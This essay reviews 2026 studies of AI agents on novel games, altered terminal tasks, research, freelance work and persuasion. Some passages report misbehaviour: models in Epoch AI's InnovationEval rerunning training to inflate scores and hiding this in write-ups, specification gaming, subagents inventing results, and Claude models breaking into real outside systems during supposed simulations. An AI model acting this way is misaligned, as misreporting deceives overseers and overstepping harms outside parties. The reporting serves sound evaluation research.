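| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Top five students | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
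| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

OpenCode is an open-source harness that lets a model run commands and keep files. Claude Code and Codex are the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models.

### Agents against students

The human players were college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game. The researchers paid them to take part, offered extra money for the highest scores, and did not let them use AI or write code. Li and colleagues picked the highest scorer separately for each game, so the "best student" scores in the top row come from more than one person.

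Opus 5.5 reached a higher peak than the average of the top three students in each game. Only the very best students had a higher peak, and Opus 5.5's mean was 7.5 points above even theirs. The average student's peak was 43.6, a little over half of Opus 5.5's.

The comparison of peaks favors the students because a lucky run raises their score much more. The top row shows the best of more than 20 students, while an agent's peak is averaged over three runs. In PrimordialSoup, a game about discovering chemical recipes, the selected student scored a perfect 100 in the first episode. Astra also reached 100 in all three runs, but needed three episodes on average.

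The comparison of mean scores, by contrast, is biased toward the agents. Li and colleagues selected students by their peak scores, so they may have missed someone who played better on average. The agents could also write programs, which the students could not. Still, the top agents scored so far above the average student that neither problem could reverse the main result, which is that these agents learn the games better than most college students do.

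The winning students have the steepest learning slope in the table, at 7.33 points per episode. This fits Chollet's view that people learn more from a little experience, but only for the winners, since the top five students improved more slowly than Opus 5.5.

People and agents also excelled at different games. The best students beat Opus 5.5 at GemForge, where players combine ingredients into increasingly valuable gems, and at Grapevine, where they find out how effects spread through a network. Opus 5.5 did better at RedEye, which requires a long series of rescue steps in the right order, and at Model Auditor, where players test a machine and then predict its outputs.

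In one run of Model Auditor, Opus 5 wrote a program to solve for the machine's hidden rule and checked that no other rule fitted the data. The two highest-scoring students ran many tests early on and none in the last episode, and one of them had stopped testing after the second episode. The records cannot show whether they stopped because they were bored, frustrated or just confident.

### Settling for what partly works

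Agents often stop looking for a better strategy once they have one that earns some points. In one run of GemForge, Opus 5 tried to combine two valuable gems, failed, and wrote "never combine tier-3 gems." It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score is 791.

The kind of feedback may be part of the reason. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who hasn't finished a level knows it. By contrast, a score of 426 can look like success to someone who doesn't know that 791 is possible. Most open-ended work gives this second kind of feedback, as when a company makes a profit but does not find out how much more it could have made.

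Li and colleagues argue that people explore more than AI agents do. They compared the order of actions in consecutive episodes, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for the agents. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents.

This evidence is rather weak. The agents in this comparison were all Opus 5 with simple memory methods, one of which keeps nothing between episodes. None used OpenCode or Claude Code, with which the same model scored much higher. The students' 33 percent is also only 13 of 39 cases, a sample small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

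Other failures come from poor planning. In a run of Haunted Inn, Opus 5 correctly listed the relevant taboos but gave each guest the first room that seemed suitable, which left no safe room for the last one. In the next episode, it held rooms back for the guests with the fewest options. So it could learn from the mistake, though its score rose only from 100 to 115, against a reference score of 200, and the guests had also changed.

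### Raw records and summaries

How an agent stores its experience affects how well it learns. The simplest method puts the full record of earlier episodes into the prompt. Other methods compress it. Reflexion has the model write short lessons after each episode, and EvoTest rewrites the instructions for the next one. Agent Workflow Memory keeps routines only from successful episodes.

With Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the full record led or tied for the lead on all four measures. Its peak of 63.3 exceeded EvoTest's 62.4 by less than the usual variation between runs, but its learning gain was 16.9 points, compared with 1.8 for EvoTest. Averaged over three models, the full record had the best mean, learning gain and slope, and Reflexion had the best peak. But with Opus 5 alone, both EvoTest and Reflexion beat the full record on peak and mean.

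A summary can mislead an agent by turning a single observation into a general rule. In one GemForge run with EvoTest, the agent combined jade with opal and got slag. Its instructions for the fifth episode told it never to combine gems of that level or the next, although it had tried only one pair and another would have worked. An agent with the full record could have seen that the rule was based on one failure. Li and colleagues caution that this case does not prove that compression explains the overall difference.

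However, full records cost about $3.09 per episode with Opus 5, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion. A job that lasts for months, such as running a shop, also produces a far longer record than a model can reread at every step, so an agent has to forget or summarize parts of it.

As on ARC-AGI-3, the harness made a large difference. Claude Code raised Opus 5's peak from 74.5 to 81.8, higher than the newer Opus 5.5 scored in OpenCode. Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 57.0 to 74.3. With Opus 5 and Kimi K3, OpenCode also beat all the memory methods. OpenCode lets the model decide when to reread its notes, run a calculation or check a plan, whereas the memory methods follow a fixed routine.

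GPT-5 Mini is an exception, scoring 34.0 in OpenCode but at least 47.0 with every fixed method, and 48.7 with no memory between episodes. Letting a model organize its own work seems to help strong models and hurt weak ones.

### Same rules, different details

Ten of the games change their menus, characters or layout in every episode while the underlying rules stay the same, so an agent gains little from only memorizing a series of moves. Li and colleagues compared learning slopes on these games with slopes on versions that repeated exactly. Opus 5's slope in OpenCode fell from 4.10 to 3.51 points per episode. The slope of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, fell from 4.90 to 2.23.

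In the game SynergyCorp, the objects on a boss's desk are clues to what the boss likes. By the tenth episode Opus 5 had learned the connection, and it scored 137, the highest possible. Sonnet 5 spent its actions testing each new boss from scratch and scored 67. In Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and refused others.

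*S3Gym*, a benchmark of seven text games, supports this. Its agents could often recognize which actions had worked without turning this into a strategy they could reuse. But the best models may have less trouble. Li and colleagues did not run their comparison of slopes on Opus 5.5 or Astra, and Qwen 3.8 Max learned slightly faster when the details changed.

### A familiar task with one hidden change

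The players in these games all know they are facing something new, but it can be harder to notice that a familiar task has changed. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied this with command-line tasks, where an agent operates a computer by typing commands. Their system, AGNI, keeps a task's goal but breaks one assumption behind a successful solution.

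AGNI first has GPT-5.5 attempt each task eight times. A model then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, for example that a folder is writable or that a command behaves as usual. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false, and builds an altered version of the task along with a new solution. The instructions do not mention the change, and the test for success stays the same. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the old solution fails, the new one works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts. It also rejects tasks on which GPT-5.5 tried to cheat.

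In one task, the agent has to count how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one attempt, the small model GPT-5.4-mini flagged its zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also flagged the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated much the same search and reported that the words were absent.

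Singh and colleagues define three quantities in terms of success rates on the original task, on the altered task, and on the altered task when the instructions disclose the change:

adaptation gap = original − altered

disclosure gain = disclosed − altered

recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 97.0 percent of the time on the originals and 74.5 percent on the altered versions, an adaptation gap of 22.5 percentage points. Telling the models about the change recovered an average of 71.7 percent of the gap across the seven models. If GPT-5.5 recovered exactly that share, disclosure raised its success rate by 16.1 points, to 90.6 percent. The models' recovery fractions ranged from 59.2 to 82.1 percent, so GPT-5.5's success rate after disclosure was between 87.8 and 93.0 percent.

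The table gives success rates in percent, with the original tasks first and the altered ones second. Each model attempted every task five times.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
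| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |

Every model did worse on every set, but performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict the size of the drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini started five points above DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ended 12 points below it.

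The gap in points can also mislead, because a model with a low original success rate has fewer points to lose. Kimi-2.6 and Mistral-Large-3 had similar gaps on Terminal-Bench 2, at 12.4 and 14.3 points respectively, but Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth of its original success rate, while Mistral-Large-3 lost about two-thirds.

Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the old solution, and most changes to a computer break nothing, so their result doesn't show that agents fail on a quarter of ordinary tasks whenever something changes. AGNI also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could sometimes solve, which gave that model an advantage over the others. The changes were fairly realistic, with 72 percent rated four or five out of five for plausibility, though GPT-5.5 was also the judge.

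The study did not test people. An unexpected encoding in a log file would also slow down an experienced system administrator, and perhaps make them fail some tasks, but nobody has measured how many. The study also did not include the best models of late 2026. Astra did so much better than GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3 that results for GPT-5.5 may be a poor guide to how its successors would perform.

### Between noticing and revising

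Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5 judge read the attempts on the altered Endless Terminals tasks and mark which of three stages each one reached. An agent recognizes a change when it treats some evidence as unexpected, diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and revises its strategy when a new approach gets past the obstacle.

| Stage reached (percent of attempts) | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
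| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognized | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised | 77.5 | 47.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something was wrong about equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much worse at working out what. It repeated a failed approach in 40.7 percent of its attempts, compared with 9.8 percent for GPT-5.5. When Grok-4.20 revised its strategy after diagnosing the problem, it passed 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when it revised without a diagnosis.

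GPT-5.5's main weakness was in recognizing that conditions had changed, which it failed to do in about one attempt in five. Once it recognized a change, it nearly always found a way around it. If this holds for later models, making them better at working around changes will not help much, because the remaining difficulty is mostly in noticing them.

An agent can miss a change because it doesn't test its work. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service, and the altered version of the task contained a setting that made the service crash on startup. One attempt launched the finished program, read the error and fixed the problem. Another only confirmed that the file existed.

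This complicates the idea that AI does well wherever a program can check the result. All of these tasks end with an automatic test, but the agent doesn't see the result until it has finished. While working, it has to think of its own checks, as people do in jobs where nobody will grade the outcome for months.

More reasoning helps some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 percent of the altered Endless Terminals tasks at low reasoning effort and 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7 percent, and fell to 70.8 percent at high effort.

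A model can also explain away evidence about its situation. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, but they tended to disregard or misread it, often in a way that let them carry on with the task.

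### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also tried to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to adapt. Each version of the training used 8,000 tasks. The table shows the results on Endless Terminals tasks that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Original | Altered | Share of success lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 80% |
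| Ordinary tasks, predicting the computer's output | 68.7% | 26.3% | 62% |
| Half ordinary, half altered | 59.8% | 29.5% | 51% |
| Half altered, naming the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 41% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at the original tasks but no more robust, since it still lost four-fifths of its successes when something changed. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half nearly tripled its success on new altered tasks. The model improved further when it had to state before each command whether it was executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

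A method called ECHO also trains the model to predict what the computer will print after each command. This addition alone raised success on altered tasks to 26.3 percent, one of the better results, even though the training included no altered tasks. A model that predicts the output may more easily detect when something else appears.

Rewarding the steps of adaptation directly was less successful. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a bonus for trying new fixes after it had diagnosed a failure or revised its approach. The model learned to produce the behavior that was rewarded, and the share of failures it followed with a command labeled as diagnosis or revision rose from 31.5 to 88.2 percent. But far more of its commands failed, and its success on altered tasks dropped from 37.9 to 25.1 percent.

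Xi, Guo and colleagues also found in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) that training on fixed conditions has narrow benefits. They trained small models in one environment at a time, such as an online shop or a simulated household. Success rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where a model had trained, but the average change in the other environments was between −3 and +7 points. One model's success at online shopping fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent after it trained in a simple grid world.

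*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that developers should train agents under many different sets of rules instead of adding more tasks under the same ones. The paper offers no new data, but the gains from training on altered tasks support its argument. It is less clear how far these gains extend. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, such training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on altered versions of the tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent. This is partly because the tasks were too hard for models of this size, since even the larger Qwen3-14B solved fewer than one in five of the originals.

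## Research and paid projects without a known answer

The games and computer tasks described so far were new to the models, but their designers knew that solutions existed. Researchers don't have that assurance, and may spend years on a question that nobody can yet answer or discover that they should have asked a different one. If AI struggles with radically new problems, this should be clearer in research than in any puzzle.

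### Open problems in mathematics and cryptography

The best evidence against the claim also comes from research. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

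That is a success rate of about 9 percent, counting partial progress. Models do far better on problems that somebody has already solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers. But memory alone can't explain even a 9 percent success rate on unsolved problems, because there are no known solutions to remember.

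It could still have combined known techniques, as mathematicians often do. On the same day, however, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction in the proof was completely new.

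The cryptography result came a little earlier, when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK that effectively halves the strength of its keys. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. A key with *n* bits of strength takes about 2^*n* steps to break, so halving 128 bits of strength cuts the steps from about 2^128 to 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

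Nobody knew the answer in any of these cases, but everyone agreed on what would count as one. A proof has to follow from the axioms, and a program such as Lean can check every step if someone writes the proof as code. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with such code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Experts have to read the others, which takes longer. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error. An attack on a signature scheme is also fairly easy to confirm once someone has described it.

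People had failed at the same tasks, so comparing AI with people here is unusually favorable to AI. The Unique Games Conjecture and HAWK are not among the problems that stay open mainly because few people have tried them.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recently published one. The researchers chose a paper that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen. They gave each model a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips (GPUs), but no internet access. Each model had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

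The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one number for each attempt, such as 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one. If a long program fails, that number does not show which line was at fault. The computer often also returns an error message, which SDPO gives to the model along with its original attempt. The model then re-estimates how likely each word should have been. Training moves the model toward these better-informed estimates, which provides a signal for every word without an outside teacher.

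Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's gain over the existing method each model achieved. On a generous reading, Sol's method reached 35 percent. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only legitimate improvements. Even that 15 percent seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI puts Fable 5's result at 2 percent, effectively no improvement.

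Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best ones. Because training is partly random, this can make even a useless method appear to help. If its score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, although these mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on.

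Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so the models must have had trouble making a good idea work as well as finding one.

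The human score is 100 percent by definition, which makes people look more reliable than they are. Researchers publish the methods that worked, and nobody knows how many other teams would have found something as good as SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours and no hints. Fable 5 was also handicapped because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

The results of InnovationEval are hard to reconcile with the theory that AI does well wherever a program can check the result, because the scoring is automatic and the models were still far from matching people. However, each trial takes a training run, and random variation can hide a small improvement, so a model can't make thousands of attempts.

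Models have done better when trials take little time and computing power. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a network as fast as possible to recognize small photographs with 94 percent accuracy. A run takes seconds on one GPU. Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it added new ideas while the other two mostly adjusted settings. It was also the best at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

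### Papers that their first authors reviewed

A score for training speed or accuracy leaves out much of research, such as choosing what to test and interpreting the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces "shadow evaluations" to cover these parts. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the findings. The agent writes its own paper, and the original researchers, who have spent months on the same question, review it as if it were a submission to a leading conference.

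The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is about how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how developers can control them. The other is about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was prepared for, in TabPFN-style models, which make predictions from tables. Claude Opus 4.8 ran each project in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs.

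| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and sent drafts to outside AI reviewers by web and email. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable version. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

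Both reviewers also thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own initial approaches. The agents' problems began when experiments went badly. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, based on small tests on artificial data. It used the remaining 110 hours to write a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called the step from a few failed signals to this conclusion "a huge leap." The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its reviewer, David Africa, noticed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting each time it discarded one.

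The agents got warnings from a copy of the model that reviewed their drafts and saw only the paper itself. In fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but neither started again with a different approach. They put too much weight on the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

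Both agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned from people, who cannot reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The agents also forgot instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, enough for NeurIPS to have rejected them without review.

A second test of the TabPFN question used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Sol found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, an improvement on the artificial datasets. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Sol too failed to contribute anything new.

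Unlike in Epoch AI's test, the agents were honest about their results. Opus 4.8 started with claims that would have made a more attractive paper but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Sol, which hid its reruns from Epoch AI, registered its hypotheses in advance here and reported a negative finding. Sol may have behaved differently because Epoch AI gave it a number to raise, while here it had to satisfy a reviewer who would read the whole argument.

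Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But anonymous reviewing can be inconsistent too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected around half of the accepted papers. Some members of the research team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward negative results.

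The age of the models is a bigger problem. Kirgis and colleagues compare the agents' failure to change course with a test in which Opus 4.8 and two other models did not improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even with a notepad. Opus 5, the next model, clearly improved with practice at the games in Learn2Play Bench. The games are different, but the weakness may already be smaller. In November, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reached a similar view of the general trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

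### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data because its researchers use agents all day. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often an agent completes a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
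| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate rose proportionally faster on longer tasks than on shorter ones, from a little over half the shorter-task rate in March to about three-quarters of it in October.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. An agent monitoring a training run has to notice trouble and report it, while serving code has to work with many other systems under heavy use. That is a more likely explanation for the gap than a difference between checkable and open-ended tasks, since a program can test whether code runs and how fast.

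OpenAI had described its method in a September report with the same main title. An AI classifier judged from each task's record whether it had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If OpenAI produced the November figures in the same way, they probably leave out much of the open-ended work, where success is hardest to establish. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may learn to avoid the tasks at which agents fail, which would exaggerate it.

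There is no human score for comparison. The time bands estimate how long a person would take, so they assume that the person would succeed. The figures also do not separate poor ideas from poor execution or giving up too early. The September report does show that people often had to correct the agents. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had involved at least one human intervention.

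In September OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A full AI researcher, its goal for March 2028, would have to do more of what people at the company still do, such as setting priorities and deciding which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was planning at this level.

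The agents are still useful. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at customer prices, and $2,400 a day in October. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

### Work for a client or an employer

Most paid work is less original than research, but in both, somebody has to be satisfied with the result. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each AI version, using the freelancer's version as the standard. The best agent at the time, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5 percent of the projects.

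Those agents are more than a year old, and agents have since become far better at long tasks, but a more recent test suggests that the gap has not closed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Both had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, so trouble with unfamiliar rules is unlikely to explain why they fell short.

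A result can fall short of an employer's demanding standard and still save a person most of the work. Agents have also completed whole projects alone. In an earlier project by Kirgis and some of the same colleagues, OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one in their research study, built and released an iPhone app without human help. A developer can run even a complicated app to see whether it works, and there are many similar apps to learn from.

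### What a failed attempt costs

Novelty alone doesn't explain where AI succeeds and fails. AI produced a proof that mathematicians had sought for years, but it usually fails at the code that serves a model, which is less novel. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who all took part in the shadow evaluations, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. That distinction explains more, including why the agents could run hundreds of experiments and still draw poor conclusions from them. But it doesn't explain the weak performance on serving code, or Epoch AI's result, since the models there had a score to aim for.

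An explanation based on the effort needed to make and check each attempt fits the evidence better. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems and ignore the nine in ten that led nowhere, because a failed proof wastes little effort and an expert or a program can usually recognize a good one. A client with one project cannot do this, and neither could Kirgis and colleagues, whose reviewers needed days for each paper.

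This also makes the results in mathematics and research harder to compare than they look. If an agent could write an acceptable research paper 9 percent of the time, the rate at which OpenAI's model made progress on open problems, two attempts would still both fail about 83 percent of the time (0.91²). The two rejections therefore cannot show that the agent would do worse at research papers than at open mathematics problems. Neither paper's score came close to acceptance, and both agents gave up on their best ideas early, which is better evidence of a real weakness.

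If AI reviewers could reliably pick out good papers, an agent could write a hundred and submit the best one, and developers could train models on the reviewers' verdicts, as they now do with proofs and programs. The shadow evaluations don't show whether the agents' own reviewer would recognize a good paper. It rejected every draft, which is encouraging, but both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

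## Experiments on one-to-one persuasion

Researchers have run many thousands of tests in which an AI talks to one stranger about one subject and tries to change the stranger's mind. The AI usually succeeds to some degree, and by 2026 it was doing so better than debating champions. These results are evidence against the other half of the old claim, that AI is bad at influencing people.

Most of these experiments measure persuasion rather than manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation gets around their judgment by deceiving them. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a made-up statistic looks like a reason to anyone who has no time to check it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses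 a broader definition that includes deception, and cites a covert experiment on Reddit in which AI accounts invented personal histories. In nearly all the studies below, the AI argues openly for one side with someone who has agreed to take part.

### A rating, a chat and another rating

The participant first rates their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, then talks with a person or an AI that argues for it, then rates the statement again. Ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the arguments, so a control group talks about something else. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 55 among people who talk to an AI about the statement, and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The effect of the AI is 15 − 2, or 13 points.

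*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments of this kind, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study, by the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, first appeared in June and has since been revised. In three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. They typed to a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

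The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the newest from the first half of 2026. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier studies.

### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against it. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. A third group, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

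| Persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 12.9 points, and the debaters achieved roughly two-thirds of that. The researchers found little sign that the group averages hid a few people who were as persuasive as the AI. They estimated the effect of each layperson, tournament winner and debater separately, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments.

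AI also led on all ten issues. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who began fairly favorable. Part of this difference may arise because someone who starts at 90 can't move up more than ten points.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the sessions and by 4.1 points after.

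The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply of that length would have taken more than eight minutes.

### More facts, no better insight

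The tie in short messages suggests that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information. If it had been better than the debaters at reading people, or able to pick the argument that would persuade a particular person, it should have kept some of that advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted checkable factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much.

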